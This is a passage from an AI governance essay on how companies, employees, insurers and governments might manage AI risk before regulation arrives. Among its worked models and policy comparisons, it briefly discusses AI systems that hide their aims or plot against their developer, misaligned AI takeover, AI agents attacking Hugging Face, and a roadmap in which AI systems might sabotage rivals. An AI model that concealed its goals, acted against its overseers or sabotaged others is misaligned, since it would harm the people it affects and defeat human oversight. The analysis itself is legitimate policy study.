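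OpenAI's position has been less consistent. On the same day as Amodei's essay, it published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the limits would come from agreement between laboratories, with no specific role for governments, and that the proposal doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. A company can ask for a law in September and an industry agreement in November without contradicting itself, but legislators have to guess which one it would lobby harder for.

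The hazard model from earlier gives a rough idea of how much a stopgap can delay legislation before it does more harm than good. In the base case, the chance of timely enforcement was 25%. If industry pacing lowers the annual chance of dangerous capability from 20% to 15%, and legislators try as hard as before, the chance of timely enforcement rises to 32%. If pacing makes legislators complacent, the benefit disappears once the annual chance of a law falls by about a third, from 10% to 6.7%.

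That is a fairly comfortable margin for a pause that really slows the frontier. A measure that reassures people without slowing anything has no margin unless it reduces risk in some other way. By this test, the Accord is more worrying than Anthropic's training delay. Embedded evaluators may alarm legislators with what they find, or their presence may persuade everyone that somebody is taking care of the problem.

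### Terms for a gap of unknown length

A company that doesn't know when regulation will arrive should write a commitment that can last until it does. Anthropic's experience suggests starting with the trigger, the condition that requires stronger safeguards. The company could not say for certain whether its models had crossed its threshold for biological risk, and a study that might have settled the question took longer to finish than the next model did. A better rule would use tests that take days or weeks and treat the threshold as crossed whenever they can't rule it out. Anthropic did this in practice when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards.

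OpenAI proposes perplexity as part of a common measure of capability. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ words, to each of which the model had given probability $p_i$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the figure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also comes from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders can't check. A company's models could therefore become much more capable without crossing a threshold set in perplexity alone.

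Companies need to review their commitments often enough to keep up with AI progress. At recent rates, the length of tasks AI can handle grows about eightfold between annual reviews. But a commitment means little if the company can rewrite it at any time. A company could review its commitment every four months, keep it in force unless it decides otherwise, and publish any weakening 60 days before it takes effect, so that staff, rivals and legislators have time to object. Anthropic's training delay has a useful default of this kind. The company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, though it alone decides whether it is satisfied.

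A commitment also has to hold when rivals don't share it. The calculation about pausing alone suggests splitting the commitment in two. A company could commit to a short delay, well within its lead, whatever its rivals do, and promise a longer one if they match it. Anthropic's 14 days could be the unconditional part and the 60 days it wants from legislators the conditional part. A rival that refused would have to explain why it wouldn't wait two months when everyone else would. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, so lawyers would have to check even a public offer like this against competition law.

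The longer delay works only if each company can tell whether the others are waiting. Checking this is the best use for embedded evaluators, because they could confirm that a company hasn't used its new model for research while revealing nothing else about the model. They would be more credible if someone other than the company chose and paid them, and if the company couldn't end their access on short notice after an unwelcome report. The agreement should also say when they may go directly to the government, because a dispute over redactions could delay a public report for too long if the danger is serious.

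Finally, a legislature should be able to adopt the wording almost unchanged. "A model that advances the frontier" is clear enough for a company that wants to keep its own promise, but an enforcement lawyer would need to know which test decides whether a model qualifies, who runs the test and when the 14 days begin. A developer could settle these questions now and put the waiting period in its SB 53 framework, which would also give other legislators a clause that has already been used.

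A company's commitment should last until an equivalent legal duty becomes enforceable, even if the law is signed much earlier. Companies will be tempted to relax once a law has passed. If they did so 18 months before it became enforceable, neither a commitment nor a legal duty would cover the most capable models so far during that time.

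## Strategies that expect no law in time

A law can force a company to adopt a safety measure it doesn't want. Without a law, every measure needs the consent of people who could refuse, often executives or engineers who didn't ask for it and have a product to ship. Planners who expect binding rules to come too late to matter, or never, therefore have to judge safety work partly by how readily those people will accept it.

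Suppose one measure would remove 30% of the risk from a company's models but delay each release by two months, while another would remove 8% and cause no delay. If the company has a 10% chance of adopting the first and a 60% chance of adopting the second, the expected reductions are 3% and 4.8%, so researchers should develop the weaker measure. If a law could compel the company to adopt either one, the first would remove almost four times as much risk. These numbers are invented, but the ranking often reverses like this when adoption is voluntary. Safeguards must also be quick to fit, because one that takes nine months is useless if the company replaces the model after four.

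There are fairly detailed plans for two such cases. In one, a responsible company has a short lead over its rivals, and in the other, a few worried employees work for a company that doesn't share their worry. These cases correspond roughly to Plans C and D on Greenblatt's ladder. Other people hope that insurers, courts and customers can do part of a regulator's job from outside the companies.

### A responsible leader with a few months to spare

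In 2026 Greenblatt and a colleague drafted an alignment roadmap to accompany *AI 2040*. They wrote it for a company that is 1–12 months ahead and whose leaders would make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, to avoid an AI takeover. The leaders still lean towards continuing, and would run a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. The roadmap divides the company's work into four phases.

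| Phase | Begins when | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Already under way | The company prepares while AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research |
| Mitigation | AI systems roughly triple the output of the company's AI research labour | The company guards against systems that may hide their aims, and puts them to work on safety |
| Pause | AI systems could run AI research and safety work themselves, if people could trust them | The company stops raising general capabilities and spends most of its lead on making the systems trustworthy |
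| After the handoff | People hand control to the systems | AI systems design their successors and deal with rivals |

The pause comes late on purpose, because more capable AI systems can do more safety research in each month of it. One of the roadmap's estimates assumes that if AI systems multiply the company's AI research labour by $a$, they speed up safety research by

$$s = a^{0.6}.$$

When $a$ is 3, at the start of the second phase, $s$ is about 1.9, so a three-month pause would produce about six months of safety work. When $a$ is 15, the same pause would produce about 15 months of work. Greenblatt's colleague gives an 80% range of 5 to 100 for $a$ at the recommended stopping point, which implies between eight months and four years of work. Four years is probably too high, since the roadmap expects safety research to fall further behind as AI speeds up, partly because people find safety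 research hard to check. A company that plans its pause this way can't know beforehand how much safety work the pause will produce.

The company would have reason to stop earlier if it were about to lose control of its systems, if it had an unusually long lead, or if a foreign rival were keeping up mainly by stealing its models. In the last case, the company would lose little by waiting, because the rival would slow down too.

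The company shouldn't use up its whole lead on the pause, because the AI systems that take over will still face competitors. The roadmap sketches four ways they might deal with these competitors. They could share an alignment method that takes few enough resources for rivals to adopt, outrun the rivals, or sabotage them. They could also help bring about regulation that binds the rivals, even though the plan is written for a world without law.

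Greenblatt and his colleague write that "arguably the most likely outcome of this plan is misaligned AI takeover", and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. This statement is hard to reconcile with the 20% takeover risk that Greenblatt gives Plan C in *AI 2040*, and is more consistent with Eli Lifland's 60% estimate. The roadmap is a rough draft, so the sentence may not be a considered forecast, but a company should not treat the plan as a safe alternative to regulation.

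The company's leaders might also fail to carry out a planned pause. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* points out that people find it especially hard to notice a reason to stop when stopping would mean abandoning a major plan. Projects also have inertia, and a manager who tells staff to stop work has to find them something else to do. Anthropic partly solved this by moving staff to security work during its training delay, but an indefinite pause would be harder to sustain.

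The roadmap includes a more drastic option, which it calls "self immolation". The company would stop improving its models, let its rivals overtake it, and put everything into safety research that the new leader could use. This would also show governments that the company took its own warnings seriously. Greenblatt and his colleague think chief executives would almost certainly refuse. The executives' obvious excuse is that a careless new leader would ignore the research, but Greenblatt and his colleague warn that this argument may be self-serving.

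### Ten people in an unwilling company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris considers a company that talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. Because the company works like a startup, the ten have some freedom to do what they think needs doing. But they have little political capital, and can continue only while letting them work is easier for the company than firing them.

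The ten's safety measures must therefore use little computing power. Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's total. The measures must also make almost no work for anyone else, because the company will drop anything that slows another team down. The ten can do complicated work as long as only they have to deal with the complications.

He gives them much the same aims as a responsible company. They can collect evidence of danger that might make their managers or the government care more, add safeguards against disaster, and try to build an AI system that people could more safely trust with further research. They can also get help from outside, where far more people share their concern.

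The most useful help depends on which companies are ahead. If one careless company leads, Shlegeris suggests that more careful companies should perhaps prioritize research that the leader can use over making their own models safer. If several companies are level and only some are careless, the ten safety-minded employees at a careless company should focus on stopping their own employer from causing a catastrophe. Other companies can produce the research that everyone shares.

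Several readers thought Shlegeris was too optimistic. One wrote that he "far overestimates the influence and resources" of such staff. Another, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost every useful measure made someone's work harder, since even asking another team for information takes up its time. This second reader would start from 1% of computing power, since ten people might be 1% of the researchers, and then cut it to perhaps 0.3% because the company would value other projects more. Greenblatt had argued for 3% because many of the team's requests would look reasonable to people who didn't care about misalignment.

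The critics are probably right about computing power. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. 3% of that would be $24 billion, and 0.3% would be $2.4 billion. An unwilling company is unlikely to give $24 billion worth of computing power to ten people working on a problem it dismisses. But the reader who proposed 0.3% also thought it was enough for useful work, so the size of the budget matters less than whether colleagues will cooperate.

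Both sides agreed that ten well-chosen people could achieve more than ten randomly chosen safety researchers, and Shlegeris's defenders said that some of the ten would need unusual political skill. Even a skilled team could fail if the company decided that worried people cause trouble and stopped hiring them, or if it moved its most dangerous project to a small trusted group. The company could also forbid the team to publish evidence of danger.

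Some of this has changed since January 2025. The open letter on pacing AI suggests that many companies now have more than ten worried employees, though signing it doesn't give them authority over releases. SB 53's whistleblower protection gives some employees a safer way to report danger if their managers ignore it.

An employee can also leave, but Shlegeris usually advises safety staff against leaving a company that has very few of them. At the company he describes, a resignation might make the news for a week and would leave nine people to do the work. He made an exception for Anthropic because it already had many safety staff, so Jacob Coxon's influential resignation from Anthropic doesn't contradict his advice.

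### Private substitutes for regulation

Several private arrangements might restrain a company whose managers ignore its safety staff. These arrangements are substitutes for a new AI statute, but they all rely on existing law.

| Substitute | Who enforces it | Existing law it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Insurers, by setting conditions, raising prices or refusing claims | Contract law, and liability law that gives companies a loss to insure against |
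| Liability suits | Injured people and courts | Tort, product liability and copyright law |
| Customers' contract terms | Customers, who can claim compensation or leave | Contract law |
| Independent audits | Anyone who can punish a bad result, such as an insurer or investor | Contract law, and rules against misleading customers and investors |
| Agreements between companies | The other companies | Contract law, and competition law that allows the agreement |

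Insurance comes closest to private regulation, because an insurer loses money when its customer is careless. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often use simulations to estimate how likely an AI system is to make errors before selling a policy, which amounts to an outside audit. Insurers can also require safeguards as a condition of cover.

But the policies are tiny compared with the possible losses. Munich Re's cover for errors by AI models has a limit of $50 million. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, so that limit equals about 13 hours of revenue. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing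 Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Insurers are removing AI from ordinary policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in filings across 49 states by mid-2026. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes standard wording that removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI. Some specialised AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems the customer can't explain, which could rule out most frontier models.

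Cyber insurance went through a similar stage. Old policies didn't mention hacking, insurers began to exclude it, and a separate market then developed to cover it. AI insurance may develop the same way, but insurers learn to set prices from many modest losses, and they can't learn to price a global catastrophe that way.

Some proposals for insuring AI depend on government help. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four policy measures to build an AI insurance market, and some industry officials have called for a federal backstop to cover liabilities. A planner who expects no government action can't rely on either. A backstop without safety conditions could also encourage recklessness, because taxpayers would pay for the worst losses.

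Liability suits have had more effect so far. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance didn't fully cover. Other plaintiffs accuse chatbots of encouraging suicides and murders. Section 230, a 1996 provision, largely shields social media companies from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics thinks it may protect AI companies less because they contribute to the content themselves.

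Copyright owners had advantages that victims of an AI catastrophe might lack. They knew whom to sue, and US law sets a range of damages for each work. Someone who falls ill from an engineered virus may never learn that an AI model helped make it, let alone which one. A suit also comes after the harm, so it can prevent a disaster only if the company fears being sued.

Contracts can shift some losses back to developers. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. As insurers exclude AI from business policies, more customers may demand such promises, which would give developers a financial reason to prevent the failures covered. However, a contract protects only the people who sign it, and no customer could have negotiated terms for the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

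An audit works only if someone acts on the result, and investors may act in ways that reduce safety. METR's finding about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress could alarm a regulator but delight a shareholder, since Zvi describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan. Insurers would be a better audience, but only if they sold policies large enough for a payout to matter to them.

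Agreements between companies need the most cooperation. Zvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow frontier AI development only if the whole industry does. A contract with financial penalties, if competition law allowed it, would give companies more reason to keep such an agreement.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary White House Accord. If someone reported a safety issue inside a company under the Accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny executives' personal liability cover. This would give executives a strong reason to fix known problems, but also a reason to prevent anyone from recording them.

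### What a company stands to lose

Defenders of a market approach can argue that AI companies need little outside pressure because a disaster would ruin them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and financial results, and that harmful incidents could lose it customers and revenue. The company has a lot to lose. Before the share sale, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic was expected to be worth more than $1 trillion.

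Suppose a precaution costs $c$ and lowers the chance of a disaster by $\Delta p$. If the disaster would cost the company $L$ and do total harm $H$, the precaution is worthwhile for the company when $\Delta p\,L > c$, and for society when

$$\Delta p\,H > c.$$

If $L$ is $1 trillion, the company should pay up to $10 billion to lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This is a much stronger incentive than most fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an emergency order for 100 days would face at most $1 billion in fines.

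The harm to society from a catastrophe, $H$, can be much larger than the loss to the company's shareholders, $L$, because most of the harm would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. Stuart Russell puts the cost of COVID at $16 trillion. At that figure, society should be willing to pay $160 billion to reduce the chance of another disaster on that scale by one percentage point. A precaution that cost between $10 billion and $160 billion would be worthwhile for the public but not for the company. Courts could narrow the gap by making the company pay its victims, but once the company ran out of money, $L$ would stop rising, even if the disaster were large enough to kill everyone.

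Competition also makes caution more expensive. If a long delay let a rival take the lead and cost the company a tenth of its value, $c$ would be $100 billion, and the delay would have to lower the chance of disaster by more than ten percentage points to benefit shareholders. According to Zvi, Anthropic's filing claims that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement. Investors who believe this will punish delay as well as disaster, and they will see the effects of a delay much sooner than those of a disaster.

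The share sale is ambiguous evidence of how likely investors think a catastrophe is. They reportedly ordered six times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, after receiving more than 90 pages describing the risks. They may have judged a catastrophe very unlikely. But they could also have placed the same orders if they thought it fairly likely and cared only about their own money, since each could lose no more than the price of the shares.

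The market argument is much stronger for smaller failures. If an AI agent makes unauthorised payments or a robot injures a worker, the victim can usually identify the supplier, and an insurer or court can put a price on the loss. Bloomberg Law notes that most AI incidents could be severe without being catastrophic. Private pressure could prevent many of these incidents even if Congress did nothing.

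### Does planning for no law make it likelier?

A plan that assumes governments won't act could make inaction more likely, as Siméon Campos's forecast could have done. Such plans tend to leave out work that might get governments to act, and companies can cite audits and insurance as proof that a law is unnecessary.

Both detailed plans partly avoid this. The roadmap asks the company to work on buying time in every phase, including by showing governments what AI systems can do and building tools to verify international agreements. Shlegeris puts evidence of danger first on his list because it could increase political will. If Greenblatt's company caught its AI system plotting against it, he would have the company tell the public and use the incident to push for Plan A.

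The objection still matters for work that displaces advocacy, and its size depends on how much the work achieves. Suppose law has a 25% chance of arriving in time, as in the earlier hazard model, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if it does and 45% if it doesn't. Some no-law work lowers the second figure by $d$ percentage points but makes timely law less likely. It does more harm than good if it reduces the chance of timely law by more than

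$$\frac{0.75\,d}{30 - d}.$$

If $d$ is 5, the fraction is 0.15, so the work would do net harm only if it cut the chance of timely law from 25% to below 10%. If $d$ is 1, a fall of 2.6 points would cancel the benefit. A team that has found an effective safeguard can therefore worry less about discouraging legislators than a team whose safeguard does almost nothing.

The ten employees probably have almost no effect on Congress, so they can concentrate on their company. But a chief executive who says that insurance makes regulation unnecessary may have a large effect, and should take that into account.

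### What keeps its value if law arrives after all

If a law does pass, cheap safeguards developed without expecting one keep most of their value, because a regulator can see that they work and how much they cost. Research designed for easy adoption could even become more valuable, since the law could require every company to use it, including those that had refused. But legislators might settle for the cheapest version, so researchers should also keep working on stronger measures that companies reject today.

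Evidence of dangerous behaviour would help to pass a law and to enforce it. The roadmap recommends keeping records that outsiders can verify, because rival companies and foreign governments might suspect a developer of staging the behaviour. If a law passes, good records that employees kept beforehand may also save inspectors months of work.

Insurers' tests and claims data would also be useful. A regulator could adopt the tests, and a law requiring frontier developers to carry insurance would create demand for larger policies. Contracts would still settle ordinary losses between a developer and its customers.

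Once a law set the same limits for everyone, private agreements to slow down and work meant only to keep a responsible company ahead would lose much of their purpose. The roadmap's safety research would still be needed, but its timetable would have to change. A company that no longer feared being overtaken could pause much earlier, before its AI systems were capable enough to take over its research.

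## Preparing governments to act later

A government that isn't ready to pass strict AI rules can still hire experts, collect information and draft laws granting the powers it might need. This work is appealing when the date of regulation is unknown, because it can start now and should shorten the delay whenever the government decides to act. But it protects people only if there is some warning of the danger and officials then use what they have prepared.

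### A choice over two years

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI models is dangerous, and nobody will know for a year whether it is. Strict rules cost society $10 billion for each year they are in force. If the models prove dangerous and the government only then starts writing a law, they cause $40 billion of damage before the law takes effect. A government that spent $1 billion preparing in the first year acts faster and limits the damage to $5 billion. Strict rules from the start prevent all of the damage.

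| Choice | Cost in year one | Expected cost in year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | $10 billion | 0.2 × 10 = $2 billion | $12 billion |
| Wait | Nothing | 0.2 × (10 + 40) = $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Prepare | $1 billion | 0.2 × (10 + 5) = $3 billion | $4 billion |

In this case, waiting is better than acting now because there is an 80% chance that nobody will need the rules. Preparing to act fast is better than either if it costs less than $7 billion. That figure is the option value, which is the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more.

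The table assumes that legislators repeal early rules after a year if the models prove safe. If they can't repeal them, acting now costs $20 billion and looks much worse. This is the usual argument for waiting, that people should learn as much as they can before making a decision they can't undo.

However, some harm can't be undone either. Suppose dangerous models have a chance $q$ of causing a catastrophe in the first year, before anyone knows about the danger, and the loss would be $L$ billion dollars. This adds $0.2qL$ to the cost of both waiting and preparing, but nothing to the cost of acting now. Acting now is then better than preparing if $0.2qL$ is more than the $8 billion between them, or

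$$qL > 40.$$

If a disaster were as costly as COVID, which Stuart Russell puts at $16 trillion, a 0.25% chance of it happening in the first year would be enough to justify strict rules immediately. Preparation is the best choice when danger builds up visibly, but it does not protect against a catastrophe that happens before there is evidence of the danger.

### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy rules for now while greatly improving their ability to regulate later. The "radical" part is the budget, since they think governments should spend almost without limit on this. A web preview of Winter and Bullock's essay lists five assumptions:

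1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years.
2. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
3. Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
4. It will eventually need some governance, because it will have both civilian and military uses.
5. Governments need years to build the capacity to govern it well.

Winter and Bullock define transformative AI as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The full essay of April 2026 omits the second assumption from its list, but still relies on something like it. They justify holding off on strict rules by observing that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. A reader who doubts that AI will follow this pattern could accept the other four assumptions and still want strict rules now.

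| Measure | What a government gains | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to a federal agency, plus public disclosure | Knowledge of test results and security practices | Small if companies already run the tests |
| Whistleblower protection | Warnings that managers might suppress | Some lawsuits and some risk to trade secrets |
| Definitions that an agency can update | Rules that keep covering the right models | Less certainty about who has to comply |
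| Government and independent testing | Its own view of what models can do | Small unless a release has to wait |
| Security standards for model weights | Control that a thief can't easily bypass | Voluntary, but possibly expensive |
| Better pay and faster hiring | Staff who can use everything else | Losing some employees to government |

The whistleblower proposal addresses a gap in current protections. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing catastrophic risks, and many other protections apply only when a company has broken a law. Winter and Bullock point out that it would probably have been legal for a company to release a model as good at finding security flaws as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without warning anyone. They support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would cover reports of "substantial and specific"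 dangers to public safety.

They also ask Congress not to override state AI laws before it has a federal rule to replace them. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a mistaken override would be hard to reverse.

They defend unlimited spending by arguing that even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money, a 5% chance of improving such an important transition would justify the cost many times over. Yet they are unconvinced when others argue that a tiny chance of extinction justifies strict rules, partly because AI's benefits might be just as large. They can hold both views only because they think their own measures risk only taxpayers' money. Their argument therefore depends heavily on whether those measures leave companies almost unaffected.

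### Are the burdens negligible?

The best evidence for the claim is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but didn't oppose the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

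Reporting results by email is cheap only if the company has already produced them. If a stricter rule required 50 extra staff at $1 million each per year, the total of $50 million would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but a small company could not.

If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, delaying its release for a six-week government test would cost the company about $380 million, more than seven times the cost of the extra staff. Such a delay is a plausible reading of Winter and Bullock's plan, since their preview includes both mandatory and voluntary government testing before release.

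Security requirements could be a burden too. The proposed standards for protecting model weights would be voluntary, except for companies that want federal grants or contracts. RAND judges that companies can't yet stop the most capable state hackers, which suggests that a demanding standard could absorb a lot of staff and slow down research.

Winter and Bullock concede that audits are less light-touch than reporting, that onerous reporting duties could harm innovation, and that overly broad whistleblower rules could help employees take trade secrets. They answer that good design and oversight can prevent this.

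The claim that these measures impose no burden holds up well for simple reports and whistleblower protection at frontier developers. It is doubtful for audits and strong security, and wrong for tests that delay a release. Those measures may still be worth having, but a legislator who was promised no burden could reasonably feel misled.

### A prepared government might not act

Winter and Bullock would give governments information and staff, but not a large expansion of emergency powers. They worry that a government could use such powers to entrench itself or punish opponents, and they think the Department of War appeared to misuse its powers against Anthropic in a contract dispute. This is a good reason for caution, but without the authority to stop a model, even well-informed officials will have to wait for Congress to vote.

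None of the five assumptions says that a prepared government will act, either. In the two-year example, suppose dangerous models do $100 billion of damage if officials never respond, and let $u$ be the chance that they do respond. Preparing then has an expected cost, in billions of dollars, of

$$1 + 0.2\,[15u + 100(1-u)].$$

Acting now still costs $12 billion if legislators leave the early rules in place once they see the danger. The inertia that keeps an existing rule in force also keeps officials from using a power they have never tried. Preparing costs more than acting now when $u$ is below about 53%. At 50%, preparing costs $12.5 billion, which is still less than the $15 billion cost of waiting.

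### What economists say about regulating while learning

In the two-year example, everyone learns the truth after a year without having to do anything. In practice, people learn about AI by building it, using it and studying it, and each of these can be dangerous or slow.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which several sectors can adopt a new technology that raises productivity but might be misused. Society learns about the risk over time, and the best path for society is gradual, convex adoption that starts slowly and then speeds up. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, describes their reason for delay as precautionary, since waiting makes people more confident that adoption won't cause harm.

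*Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that faster growth calls for slower adoption if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more productive technology then does more harm when something goes wrong. Firms don't adopt at the right pace by themselves because they don't bear all the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but usually isn't enough.

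The model is less useful for dangers that appear before adoption. Slower adoption by hospitals or banks would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began inside a test.

In Gans's model, the right pace of adoption depends heavily on how society learns about harms. Society can wait for laboratory studies if they can reveal a harm, but if the harm appears only in use, slower adoption also means slower learning. Suppose an AI system misdiagnoses one patient in 10,000, and each hospital treats 1,000 patients a month. A single hospital would see one error every ten months, while 100 hospitals would see ten a month. Wider use is a reasonable way to learn if the errors are small and the hospitals can switch the system off, but it would be a terrible way to find out whether a model can take control of its own data centre.

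Koh and Sanguanmoo, who proposed the adaptive speed limit described earlier, assume that a firm can't undo the development of a technology, so restraint today has option value because it keeps open the choice to halt tomorrow. In June 2026, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems hadn't caused significant harm and building them had taught people a lot. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The absence of serious harm was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looked in June, though the attack doesn't prove that the letter was right.

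*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) considers a regulator who doesn't know how much more the firms know. It recommends a fixed tax combined with a hard quota that tightens or loosens as the regulator's beliefs change. Like the speed limit, this policy can start before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is. But both rules need something measurable to limit, and a regulator who chose a poor measure of AI capability would limit the wrong thing.

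### Can a regulator limit both risk and delay?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI below a ceiling and to limit how long regulation delays AI development. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

In the model, a company divides a growing supply of computing power among its customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example. At full speed, AI would go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the company has 30 months in total.

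Without any safety research, the last model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling. With all the computing power devoted to it, safety research of the assumed productivity would reduce the risk at a continuous rate of 0.236 a month. Getting below the ceiling would take at least

$$\frac{\ln 57}{0.236} \approx 17 \text{ months}.$$

If safety research were half as productive as assumed, it would take 34 months, which is longer than the company has. The company cannot keep both promises under any rule if productivity is below 57% of the assumed value.

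Gan also finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of that value. For the first year, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original development path with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and use the rest for safety research. Even at the lowest productivity for which this works, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Under this policy, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. It is unknown whether any policy would work if productivity is between 57% and 69% of that value.

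This policy is hard to imagine in practice because customers would get no service for 30 months. A company without customers would struggle to pay for four times as much computing power, but the model assumes the supply grows regardless. It also assumes that assessors can measure the risk, that the company follows the rule, and that safety lessons from early models still apply to later ones. If half of those lessons become useless over the whole period and research on later models is three times as productive, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the first month to about the ninth.

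In the model, the domestic rules that the AI Futures Project proposed would raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieved nothing. Setting minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety would raise it by about 5 percentage points, and restricting AI research to older models would raise it by about 17. Both rules would make the world spend longer with dangerous models without making those models any safer.

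For a government preparing to regulate, the most useful result is how much it could gain by measuring the productivity of safety work, meaning how much that work reduces risk. If officials could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, they could keep both promises with a version of the policy that gives up 4.1% of five-year services instead of 13%. Research on this productivity could therefore be worth a lot even if it never produced a new safeguard.

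### When delay multiplies the damage

Preparation helps more if harm grows quickly. Suppose an unprepared government needs a year to respond to a spreading AI failure and a prepared one needs three months. If the damage increases by the same amount each month, the faster response cuts the total to a quarter. If the damage doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold in a year but only twofold in three months, so the faster response cuts it to an eighth.

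*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* compares AI failures to epidemics. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it, so the case for strong action can weaken as the evidence improves. In AI red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. The paper suggests tightening safety standards when interim red-teaming results reveal a dangerous capability, without waiting for the final report.

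The comparison is most convincing for AI systems connected to many other systems, because a flaw in a widely used model could affect power, water and finance at once. A flaw in an isolated model would probably not spread. Officials who are preparing to act should therefore find out which infrastructure depends on the same few models, so they know where a three-month response would be too slow.

### Writing rules for an unknown date

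A legislature that doesn't know when it will need a rule can write one that takes effect when a trigger is met, such as a dangerous capability, a set amount of computing power or an incident. Legislators can then debate the rule calmly and in advance, but they have to choose the trigger before they know what the danger will look like.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) shows how quickly a regulatory threshold based on computing power can start to miss capable models. Shortly before Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power when someone asks a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but the bill almost certainly would not have covered it. Counting the computing power is also difficult. Officials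 would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data, and companies could exploit these decisions to stay just below the threshold.

A cost threshold has similar problems. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind its R1 system. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the full cost was higher. Even so, legislators would have had to pass a new bill to change the threshold.

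Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing power. A spending threshold is harder to evade and doesn't depend on how a company trains its models. It also covers activities that aren't tied to a single model, such as guarding research secrets. But it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

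A trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities would avoid these substitutes if tests were good enough. Suppose developers release 30 frontier models a year, of which three are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models but also flags 10% of the safe ones. It would flag about 2.4 dangerous models and 2.7 safe ones, so more than half of the alarms would be false. If officials set a higher bar for flagging a model, the test might flag only 2% of the safe models but miss half of the dangerous ones. Anthropic had trouble with its own capability thresholds for much the same reason. An incident is easier to recognise, but a government that waits for one acts only after at least some harm has been done, and companies may be the only ones who know about it.

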